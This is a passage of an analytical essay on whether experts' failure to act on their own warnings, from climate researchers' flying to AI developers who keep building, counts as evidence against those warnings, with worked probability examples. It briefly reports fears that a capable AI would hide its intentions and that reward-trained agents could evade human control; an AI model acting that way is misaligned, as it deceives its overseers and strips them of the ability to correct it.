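A critic who shows that a witness is unreliable normally gets only to the middle row. If she warns people to win attention or research grants, her warning carries no information, and the onlooker should go back to the 20% he started with but has no reason to go lower. To reach the bottom row, the critic must show that she believes the opposite of what she says, and he must also trust that belief. He is then treating her as a liar whose private judgment is good. That is possible, as it was for Roeder at US Radium, but it needs separate evidence.

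Tu quoque, Latin for "you too", is the fallacy of rejecting a claim because the person making it doesn't act on it. If a doctor in the 1950s smoked while telling a patient to give up cigarettes, the patient would have been foolish to conclude that cigarettes were safe. The case against them rested on counts of lung cancer patients, which the doctor's habit didn't affect.

When people have only an expert's word that something is dangerous, they are relying on her sincerity, so they can fairly count her failure to act on her own warning as evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on which action she fails to take. It should be one she would very probably take if she believed the warning, because it is easy, within her power and useful to her. A doctor who warns against smoking but still smokes would benefit greatly from quitting, but addiction explains why he doesn't, even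 if he has no doubt about the danger.

Inconsistency can also be evidence about the advice. If a researcher tells an audience that it is easy to use less energy but doesn't manage it herself, her failure is a reason to think that it is hard, but not a reason to expect less warming.

### The climate researcher with a large house

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, measured how audiences respond to this kind of inconsistency. They recruited 3,646 Americans online and asked each to read about a talk by a leading climate researcher with over 150 publications. He advised his audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport, and recommended one of six public policies. Someone then asked about his own energy use. In one version, he had a modest home, a low energy bill and efficient appliances.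 In the other, he had a large home and a high bill, and had not bought green electricity or efficient appliances.

Participants rated six statements about him, and the researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from −1 to +1. The 2016 figures come from the team's first study, which used a similar story.

| | Low energy use at home | High energy use at home |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility, 2016 study | +0.55 | 0.00 |
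| Credibility, 2019 study | +0.51 | +0.07 |

In the later study, participants also supported the policy he recommended less when he used a lot of energy, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The exception was renewable energy, which was popular whoever proposed it.

Part of the drop in credibility was built into the measure, because one of the six statements was that his behaviour matched his advice. But even if every reader had moved from one end of the scale to the other on that statement, that change would account for only 0.33 of the 0.44 difference in the 2019 study, so readers must have trusted him less in other ways too.

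We don't know whether readers went on to the fourth line of the argument. The survey asked if climate change was happening, but the published analysis uses the answers to help explain credibility, policy support and plans to save energy. It doesn't test whether the researcher's energy use affected those answers. He had the same publications in both versions, so a reader who became less worried about the climate after learning of his energy use would have been committing the tu quoque fallacy, though it would have been more reasonable to feel less inclined to follow his household advice.

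In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, a researcher who had once used a lot of energy and then cut back was about as credible as one who had always used little. Participants judged him by his current behaviour. That seems sensible if they wanted to know whether he was sincere, but cutting back had not given him any new knowledge about the atmosphere.

Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* reports that audiences also reacted more to energy use at home than to flying, although flying is a much larger part of a researcher's footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that people may excuse flights as part of the job. If so, the audiences' reaction was fairly sensible. A researcher whose job requires flights will take them whatever she believes, so they are weak evidence of her beliefs. Her energy use at home is better evidence, because her employer doesn't require her to have a large house.

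In Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016), Attari said that climate researchers, including the three who ran the study, needed to make strong efforts to cut their emissions. Their survey results would be no sounder if all three had given up flying.

### How much climate researchers fly

Whitmarsh and colleagues asked whether climate researchers behave differently from other academics. In August 2017 they emailed about 10,000 people at 30 universities chosen from the top, middle and bottom thirds of a world ranking, and they also recruited through an environmental science network. They received 1,408 replies. Climate change or sustainability was a major part of the work of 219 respondents, whom the researchers called experts and compared with about 830 academics who did not work on the subject at all.

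The experts flew more for work than other researchers. Cardiff University's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers, first global study suggests* gives typical figures of two or three flights a year for experts and two for the others. The accepted manuscript gives five and four, but those figures appear to come from adding up the survey's answer codes as if they were flights, when a code of 2 meant once a year. The university's figures are probably right.

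Experts also did more fieldwork, but this explained only part of the gap. Professors flew more than junior staff, researchers in Europe flew less than those elsewhere, and people who flew a lot on holiday also flew a lot for work. After allowing for factors like these, the survey detected no link between how worried people were about climate change and how often they flew.

If worried academics fly about as much as unworried ones, as that last result suggests, the likelihood ratio of a flight is close to 1, and a critic who counts a researcher's flights learns almost nothing about what she believes. This is to be expected, because warming is a shared hazard. Giving up a flight to a conference makes a researcher no safer, so her decision depends mostly on her conscience and her career. A better test of whether she believes her forecast would be a choice that affects her own family's safety,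 such as whether to buy a house on a low-lying coast to leave to her grandchildren.

The same survey shows that the experts did act on their worry in ways that a count of flights would miss.

| Because of the carbon footprint | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Bought carbon offsets for work flights at least occasionally | 44% | 26% |
| Took other transport for work in the past year | 38% | 17% |
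| Decided against a work trip in the past year | 29% | 5% |

Experts were nearly six times as likely as other academics to say they had stayed away from an event for this reason. Only 14% of those contacted replied, and academics who had made sacrifices may have been keener to answer. But the gap is large, and missed trips are easy to overlook, as were the bolts in Reasenberg's house if you only asked whether he had moved. Someone who gets more invitations can both accept more and refuse more, so the experts' extra flights are compatible with their extra restraint.

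Whitmarsh and colleagues also ran an experiment with 362 researchers, some of whom read about the damage flying does. Reading about it made them more willing to say they would fly less. In general, people's attitudes predicted what they were willing to do, but their circumstances predicted what they did better than their attitudes did.

### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, applies the argument to people who fear that AI will kill everyone. He says that if they mean it, they should be short, which means holding investments that pay when markets fall. For example, they could buy put options, contracts that let the holder sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. A put with a fixed price far below today's is "out of the money", so it is cheap and pays only after a steep fall.

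In August 2026 Cowen answered a reply from the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers expected AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against the market a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen says that people can keep their ordinary investments and spend 5,000 or 10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. He argues that many or most of the bad scenarios include catastrophes in which the puts would pay off before the end. If nothing happens, the buyer can treat the money as the cost of mistakenly buying insurance. Few of the worriers do this, and he suspects that deep down they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

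Each of the worriers' replies has some force. The first is that markets may rise until disaster strikes. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that people worried about AI safety mostly advised him to buy, recommending Nvidia shares or a job at Anthropic with pay in stock. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this may end in extinction, and for an investor the first belief matters more. In market terms, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the worriers' position looks so much like the optimists'.

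This explains why a worrier wouldn't bet her savings on a crash, but Cowen isn't asking her to. She can own Nvidia shares and a few puts. He is also right that owning Nvidia shares is weak evidence of her fears, since anyone who expects AI to make money might own them.

The next reply is that people can't use their winnings if they are dead. Cowen's point about intermediate catastrophes answers this well for worriers who expect a series of worsening disasters over several years, since they would have time to spend their winnings or use them to help other people. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, a Marginal Revolution post from October 2024, he suggested sending the profits to Somalia. But he also reports there that many worriers had told him the end would come as a complete surprise, because a capable AI would hide its intentions, and puts would be useless to anyone who believes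 that.

A put option insures against a fall in share prices, so it pays out in a catastrophe only if prices fall. If AI systems gradually took control of the economy from people, company profits might keep rising while everyone's prospects got worse.

### What the puts would cost

Long-term insurance against a crash is expensive because the buyer pays every year and doesn't know which year matters. In an example with invented but reasonable numbers, $5,000 buys puts that pay $100,000 if the market halves within a year. Ordinary crashes of that size have a 3% chance each year, so the puts are worth $3,000 on average, and sellers charge the other $2,000 for taking the risk. The sellers in this example ignore AI completely, as Cowen's critics suggest they might.

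| Extra yearly chance of a crash caused by AI, with time to spend the money | Average payout from $5,000 of puts |
|---|---|
| None | $3,000 |
| 1% | $4,000 |
| 2% | $5,000 |
| 3% | $6,000 |

A worrier breaks even if the chance of a crash of this kind is 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 20% and thinks half of the routes to it would begin with such a crash. That implies a chance of only about 1% a year, so she would lose $1,000 a year on average by buying. If she instead puts extinction at 50%, the chance is nearly 3% a year, and she should probably buy.

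So Cowen's challenge is strong against people who are very alarmed and also expect visible disasters first. It is much weaker against someone who fears a 5% or 10% chance of extinction, though that would still be an enormous danger. Some worriers say that markets are bad at pricing such risks, and Cowen replies that this is all the more reason to buy puts. But the example already assumes that sellers add nothing to the price of puts for AI risk, and a moderately worried buyer still loses money on average.

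Buying the puts would also be an ambiguous sign. A cautious investor with no fear of AI might buy them because $100,000 would be worth more to her after a crash than before, and so might somebody who thinks AI is a bubble. This is the identification problem again, since buying a put reflects both a view of share prices and an attitude to risk.

Not owning out-of-the-money puts is even weaker evidence that someone isn't worried about AI, because very few people buy them for any reason. Suppose 1% of unworried people and 5% of worried people own some. Then 99% of the unworried and 95% of the worried own none, a likelihood ratio of 1.04. One worker's staying in her job gave about the same ratio in Robinson's data.

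Cowen also chose which act to ask about. Other worried people have made much greater sacrifices than $5,000. UnHerd describes a man two weeks into a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, in protest at the race to build superintelligence. If sincere people had a 90% chance of doing each of twenty acts that fit their warning, independently of the others, only 12% would do all twenty (0.9²⁰). A critic who searched the list for a missing act would find one in nearly nine out of ten sincere people.

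Cowen also argued in the 2024 post that if markets won't fall at least partly in advance, the worriers are predicting that no investor will ever be persuaded, which he takes as a sign of a weak case. But an investor can be persuaded and still keep his shares because, as Chivers argued, he might expect large profits for as long as people survive. If fear of extinction did spread among investors, economists would expect to see it first in how much people save and how much interest they charge on loans.

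### Skipping the pension

People who don't expect to reach old age have little reason to save for it. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recalled colleagues who had skipped its pension plan because they didn't expect to live to collect. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* reported that Nate Soares had put nothing into his retirement account for about ten years. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to general-purpose AI, estimated a more than 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction in less than a decade.

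Soares's decision not to save for retirement passes the tests that the puts failed. Nearly everybody with a good salary has the chance to save, the choice affects the person's own future, and it depends on how long he expects to live. Not saving also costs Soares little if he is right but a lot if he is wrong, so a well-paid person would be unlikely to do it merely for show. IBTimes UK fairly describes it as evidence of his conviction, not proof of his forecast. Ellsberg's colleagues must have been just as sincere, and the war they feared has not happened. Their forecast may still have been reasonable, since a few decades without a nuclear war are fairly likely even if the yearly risk is 1%.

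Critics more often point to worriers who do save, but saving for retirement can make sense even for someone who thinks the danger is high. At 4% a year above inflation, $1,000 saved at 35 grows to about $3,240 by 65. If a dollar is as useful to the saver then as now, she does better to keep saving unless she thinks there is more than a 69% chance that she won't be there to spend it (1 − 1,000/3,240). If her employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, that threshold rises to 79%. A person who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 50% can therefore keep paying into her pension without being a hypocrite.

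A decision not to save for retirement is ambiguous in a different way, because a person might make it expecting either to be dead by then or to be rich. Elon Musk, according to IBTimes UK, has argued that AI could produce such abundance that conventional retirement savings will matter less. We know that Soares expects to be dead because he has said so.

### Saving under the threat of war

The economist Joel Slemrod looked for the same behaviour in whole populations. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986), he added a measure of the nuclear threat to a standard statistical model of postwar American saving. One version used the "doomsday clock", which shows how close the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* think the world is to nuclear war. Another used the amount of press coverage. With each measure, people saved much less when the threat was higher, though Slemrod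 did not regard the tests as conclusive.

Comparisons between countries and between individuals are consistent with this. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* used Gallup surveys from twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Where 10% more of the population thought a world war likely, net private saving was 4.1 percentage points lower. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, analysed telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to save, even after adjustment for many personal characteristics.

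The estimate for countries seems too large to be the effect of fear alone. If only the extra 10% of people who expect war changed their behaviour, each would have to cut saving by about 41% of income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points, and hardly anyone saves that much. Perhaps everybody is a little more afraid in a country where more people expect war, or perhaps fearful countries differ in some way that the study didn't measure. The survey of individuals is better evidence for the critic's second line, because it compares people in the same economy at the same time.

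All three studies support the view that people who fear a catastrophe act on that fear to some extent, but they don't show that the fear was accurate. The editors of the *Bulletin* knew a good deal about nuclear weapons, but most savers learned about the danger from the news.

### Interest rates and the end of the world

If fear of catastrophe makes people save less, it should also make borrowing more expensive, because lenders want more in return for waiting. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), three economists use this to look for investors' expectations about AI in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In a simple version of the standard theory:

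real interest rate ≈ impatience + 2 × growth + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer to have things now rather than later. Growth matters because people who expect to be richer later would rather borrow than save. It is multiplied by 2 to reflect how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With impatience at 0.5% and growth at 1% a year, the interest rate is 2.5%. It rises to 4.5% if investors come to expect either 2% growth, or 1% growth and a 2% chance each year that everyone will die.

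We therefore can't tell from a high interest rate, any more than from an empty pension account, whether investors expect abundance or extinction. A low rate might mean that they expect neither. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Interest rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth when Halperin discussed the puzzle in March 2026 in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

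A third possibility is that the simple theory is wrong. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes a paper's abstract describing a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. According to the abstract, bond yields should be read with caution as a signal of what markets expect.

The rate is also very weak evidence of what AI researchers in particular believe, because their savings are too small to move it noticeably. If 5,000 of them each stopped saving $50,000 a year, they would withhold $250 million. That is less than a thousandth of 1% of the US government's debt alone, which has a market value of about $32 trillion.

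### Bond yields when a new model comes out

A researcher can learn more from changes in interest rates than from their level if she knows when the news arrived. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields, the yearly return to someone who buys a bond today, around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On the simple theory, yields should rise if a release makes investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

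Bond yields fell around the AI releases, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. To see if chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi measured the changes around randomly chosen dates in the same years, repeating the process 5,000 times. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, a result as extreme as theirs would arise by chance about 4% of the time when they looked at 15 trading days on either side of a release. With 30 days on either side, it was 13%, which is weak evidence. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for general AI.

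Marginal Revolution's post on the paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answered the title's question with "No". But Andrews and Farboodi conclude in the paper's revised version that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously, since bond prices move when a model comes out, even though bonds are unrelated to AI. They can't tell whether investors are changing their expectations of growth or of an extreme outcome, meaning either human extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs bonds. On the simple theory, the average release lowered either the growth investors expect by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance they give an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

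The second reading is hard to accept as a full explanation. Thirty reductions of 0.098 percentage points add up to nearly 3 points. Unless other news raised investors' fears in between, they would have had to believe in November 2022 that there was a 3% chance every year of extinction or unlimited plenty.

Yields could also have fallen for reasons other than fear or disappointment. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth brings the government much more in tax than it adds to spending. Good news about AI then makes government bonds safer, so investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on Andrews and Farboodi's method, reports that yields rise after the release of models that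 anyone can download, which is hard to explain if every release is treated as the same kind of news.

Andrews and Farboodi can separate some of these beliefs by comparing an ordinary government bond with an inflation-protected one that pays on the same date. If everyone is dead by then, neither bond is worth anything to its owner, so a change in the chance of extinction changes both prices in the same proportion. If the ratio of the prices changes, investors must have changed their minds about something else, such as growth or inflation in a world where people are still alive to be paid. The comparison can't separate extinction from unlimited plenty, because either would make both bonds worthless, so someone would have to ask investors which one they have in mind.

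## AI developers who go on building

An onlooker can only guess from prices what investors expect of AI, but many of the people who build it have said what they expect. Some say that it may kill everyone, and they go on building it. An editorial, Financial Express' *AI’s safety reckoning* (2026), asked why safety had come second to speed if the people closest to the technology think such risks even remotely plausible. Some onlookers answer that the builders can't really think so. Their argument usually runs:

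1. The head of an AI company knows the technology better than the public does.
2. If he builds an unsafe AI, he will die, and so will his family and friends.
3. He would stop if he thought that at all likely.
4. He hasn't stopped, so the risk is small.

### The king and the vaccine

One defender of this argument compared such a leader to a king who wants to give his people a new vaccine. The king's opponents say the vaccine will kill everyone, but he takes it too, so he dies if he is wrong.

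The argument is strongest when it also draws on what leaders know and how they behave. Developers work with new systems before the public sees them, which is why *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls it reckless to ignore what insiders say. Money would not protect developers from human extinction. Yet AI companies hire, launch products and prepare to sell shares, and people who expect to be killed don't usually behave like that.

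The comparison fails because the king could have refused the injection. By accepting it, he shows that he trusts the vaccine. An AI executive can't opt out of a shared hazard, so his exposure shows nothing about what he believes. He chooses only whether to keep building. Under the assumptions in the earlier section on shared hazards, a selfish leader with four determined rivals would keep building even if she put the chance of catastrophe at 80%.

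Another participant in the same debate replied that nobody would keep using a medicine that killed people within a week. But a ruler who stood to profit could easily persuade himself that a vaccine was safe if the deaths came ten years later. AI developers similarly get money and status now, while the disaster some of them fear would come later.

The developers' calm at work may also be a response to current systems rather than the ones they fear. VandeHei and Allen point out that the insiders aren't calling today's AI an imminent threat, but fear what may happen once AI can improve itself. A developer can therefore be relaxed around current models and still believe that later ones could be dangerous.

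### What the staff say

In September 2026 two research leaders at Anthropic publicly described their fears while still working there, in response to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned with a similar warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's work on alignment science, research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and was not clearly on track to have one.

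Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also said researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

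*Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page from the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects several AI executives' estimates of the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

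VandeHei and Allen spoke to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly frightened, so the claim that insiders show little alarm is out of date.

Marks's remark about seniority is a problem for the shared-fate argument, because senior people see the most and have the most power to stop. If they are also the most worried, they can't be staying because they think the danger is small. But Marks was giving an impression, and there is more than one possible explanation for it. Senior staff may worry more because they have seen more. Or Anthropic, whose founders wanted it to be more safety-conscious than OpenAI, may have attracted the most worried people first. Suppose 60% of its early recruits were worried when they arrived, and 20% of later ones. The senior staff would then be three times as likely to be worried as the rest, even if they had learned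 nothing new since joining. An outsider could tell which explanation is right by asking senior employees when they began to worry.

### What staying adds to a stated belief

Once we know what an expert believes about a danger, we usually learn nothing more about it from her staying. But we aren't certain that Hubinger believes what he says, so his staying could still matter by making us doubt that he means it.

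Suppose an onlooker thinks there is an 80% chance that he believes his stated figure of 10%, and a 20% chance that he privately believes 1%. If she trusts whatever he really believes, her own estimate of the danger is the weighted average, 8.2%. She then learns that he has stayed. She assumes that 95% of people in his position would stay if they privately put the danger at 1%. The table shows how much his staying should change her estimate.

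| Share of sincere worriers who would stay | Chance that he means it, given that he stays | Her estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 78% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 68% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% |

To cut her estimate by more than half, she would have to believe that nine in ten people who are sincerely worried would resign. Even then her estimate would be 3.7%, far more than people who make this argument mean by a small risk. She might also think that Hubinger is sincere but mistaken. That is a good reason to discount his figure, but his staying isn't evidence that he is mistaken.

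### Could the warnings be a sales pitch?

Critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, or to invite regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. The companies do have a great deal to gain from attention. In June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reports that its valuation could approach $2 trillion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had submitted the full registration document to the American regulator by late October.

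In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives two good reasons to doubt this account. First, experts outside the big companies are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Second, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

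The second reason is weaker than it looks, because warning about AI could be profitable even before a company existed. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that around 2015 a talented executive could attract tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. Hubinger's post is harder to explain as marketing, because The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reports that the post could complicate the share sale.

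Executives also seem to say less about extinction when more depends on their answer. Coxon said that many of them choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. When Altman listed his concerns to Congress in 2023, he left out the threat he had described in 2015, according to another page of the book's companion, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. In September 2026 a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares, posting as So8res (2026), complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Soares campaigns against these companies, so he isn't a neutral judge, but a company using extinction as a sales pitch would probably have prepared a better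 answer.

The staff who posted in September were very probably sincere, but their figures could still be wrong and are much less independent than they look. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke defends their sincerity by pointing out that people in this community have been writing about AI killing everyone since the mid-2000s. A newcomer who has read the same essays as his colleagues will tend to reach a similar figure.

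### Seven reasons to keep working

A 2023 blog post for lay readers listed seven reasons why researchers who fear extinction continue to work on AI. In the right-hand column below, we consider whether each reason would still hold if the danger turned out to be large.

| Reason for continuing | Would it still apply if the danger were large? |
|---|---|
| My own research isn't the risky part | Yes |
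| Advanced AI is inevitable, and more likely to go well if I am involved | Yes, and with more force |
| It is far enough away that I can work on AI for now | Yes, if the danger is also distant |
| Science is worth doing for its own sake | Yes, for someone who puts science first |
| The benefits outweigh even a risk of extinction | Up to a limit |
| AI will remove more catastrophic risk than it adds | Up to a limit |
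| Advanced AI is worth building even if it kills everyone | Yes |

Hardly anybody gives the last reason, but some eminent people have come close. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Someone who thinks like that would keep building at any level of risk.

If a researcher's reason for building AI justifies only a limited risk, it reveals something about her beliefs. Suppose she thinks that other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, have a 10% chance of ending civilisation this century, and that advanced AI would halve that chance. She would then accept up to 5 percentage points of extra risk from AI itself. If she also expects AI to make everybody's life twice as good, she might accept far more. Under the formula for large risks, *B* / (*L* + *B*),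 where *B* is the gain and *L* is the current value of a life, a gain that doubles that value justifies a risk of death of up to 50%. Knowing that she puts the risk below either limit would not reassure anyone else.

We can also use the list to estimate roughly how strongly a researcher's decision to stay suggests that the danger is small. Suppose 100 researchers would all stay if the danger were small. Sixty of them have reasons to stay at any level of danger, and half of the other forty would leave if they found that it was large. All 100 would therefore stay if the danger were small and 80 if it were large, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25. If the researchers judge the danger correctly, seeing one of them stay would lower an onlooker's estimate of the chance of a large danger from 20% to about 17%.

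Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* adds that companies think they have to build dangerous AI before they can learn to make it safe. This argument also gets stronger as the danger grows, because there is more to learn.

Goedecke describes a belief that could make a frightened researcher work harder. Some researchers expect the first AI that can improve itself to pull so far ahead that it could shut down every rival project. A researcher who believes this and trusts herself to build a safe one would think she has to get there before somebody careless does. Others might mistake her hard work for enthusiasm. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* asks why an explosion in AI's abilities would be any safer because it started at Anthropic. That is a fair question about whether her plan would work, but she could sincerely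 believe in the plan even if it is a bad one.

### Shares that pay only if people survive

The 2023 list leaves out money, although Marks gives two main reasons developers continue: commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. An employee who owns 0.001% of a company worth $2 trillion has shares worth $20 million. Companies usually hand over such shares in stages, and an employee who leaves early loses those not yet received. Coxon resigned two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

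Fear of extinction weakens this incentive only in proportion to the risk, because the employee loses the benefit of the money only if she dies before spending it. If she puts the chance of that extinction at 10%, her $20 million is worth $18 million to her on average, and at 50% it is still worth $10 million. Resigning would lose her the money if humanity survived, and would make her hardly any safer. A worried employee therefore has almost as much financial reason to stay as a confident one.

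Large shareholdings also make it comfortable to believe that AI is safe. If comfort were the main influence on beliefs at Anthropic, the largest shareholders should be the least worried. They are presumably the senior staff, whom Marks describes as the most concerned. Owning shares doesn't seem to have removed their fears, though it may have helped convince them that building AI is the right response.

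### A seat on OpenAI's board

Some people move closer to a danger because they want a say in how others handle it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. When Goedecke wrote in September 2026 that Christiano had "joined OpenAI", the phrase referred to this oversight role, not to a job building models. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, adds that Christiano would also sit on the commercial company's board as a non-voting observer.

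In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he thinks AI may soon automate AI research, and that this could produce superintelligent systems within months. Developers currently train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which he fears could lead the agents to evade human control. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

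Christiano puts the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the risk rises to about 6% a year in the second and third years, if nothing has gone wrong by then. Hubinger's 10% over a decade works out at only about 1% a year, but he gave it as a minimum, and for a narrower event. He meant the death of all humans, while Christiano thinks most people could die if we lost control. Christiano says his numbers express subjective belief and are not based on a precise model.

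Taking Christiano's arrival as a sign that OpenAI was safe would repeat the mistake of the tourist at Galeras, who felt safer because so many volcanologists had come. People are most likely to want a seat on a safety committee when they think there is a serious danger to oversee. Christiano himself says that his joining is not an endorsement, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

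People can easily overrate how much good their own presence will do, and a board seat brings influence and prestige whether or not it makes anyone safer. Outsiders could at least test his reason in a year or two by asking which of OpenAI's decisions the committee had changed.

Elon Musk gave a less demanding reason for taking part. He had once warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and later started his own AI company. In 2025 he said that AI was coming whatever he did, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, and said that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

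### Beliefs that nobody feels

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they need to explain why well-informed people are trying to build it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* accepts that the incentives are real, since an engineer who can't change the outcome may as well have the salary and the interesting company. But Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation overstates how much people calculate, and they also offer psychological explanations.

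One explanation is habituation. AI researchers swap estimates of the chance of doom as small talk, so a number that would horrify an outsider comes to sound normal. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, and the lower end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times as high. Anaesthetists probably also grew used to a death rate that looked low compared with the rest of surgery. By the 1950s between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 patients died from anaesthesia, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Anaesthetists then adopted some simple monitoring standards and cut it roughly a hundredfold.

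Another explanation for why developers go on building is optimism. Company founders tend to overestimate their chances, and people who in 2015 expected alignment to be very difficult did not found OpenAI. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic group is the one that goes ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares's most speculative suggestion, which they present as a guess, is that some executives don't feel what they say. A person's public words, private thoughts and actual expectations can differ from one another. Before starting an AI company, one founder said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone picturing the deaths of his friends' children could have made that joke.

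They also give examples of brilliant people who harmed themselves through recklessness or delusion. One is the statistician Ronald Fisher, who smoked. People who denied the link between cigarettes and lung cancer used his arguments. He died of colon cancer, which long-term smokers get 39% more often than non-smokers. That implies about a 28% chance (0.39 / 1.39) that smoking caused his cancer, so he is a poor example of someone killed by his own mistake.

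Psychological explanations of this kind fit any developer who keeps working. If he says that AI is safe, he is deluding himself, and if he says that it is dangerous, he is used to the danger or doesn't feel it. But people who build harmless products are also optimistic and also get used to their work. If these explanations are right, developers would carry on almost as readily with a deadly technology as with a safe one. The explanations are a good reply to someone who infers safety from the developers' calm, but they give no reason to think that AI is dangerous.

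Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering*, they write that questions about executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave, and ask readers to examine the technology instead.

Parts of their account can be tested. If habituation were the main cause of calm, long-serving staff should be calmer than new recruits. Marks's remark suggests the opposite, although senior staff also see more and may not have served longest. If founders were unusually optimistic, their early estimates of the danger should be lower than those of equally qualified people who chose not to start companies. Researchers could check this by comparing what both groups wrote at the time.

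### Scientists who think the risk is small

Many researchers build AI because they think, on technical grounds, that it won't destroy anyone. In 2023, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. He has long argued that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, won't lead to human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate unless somebody builds one in.

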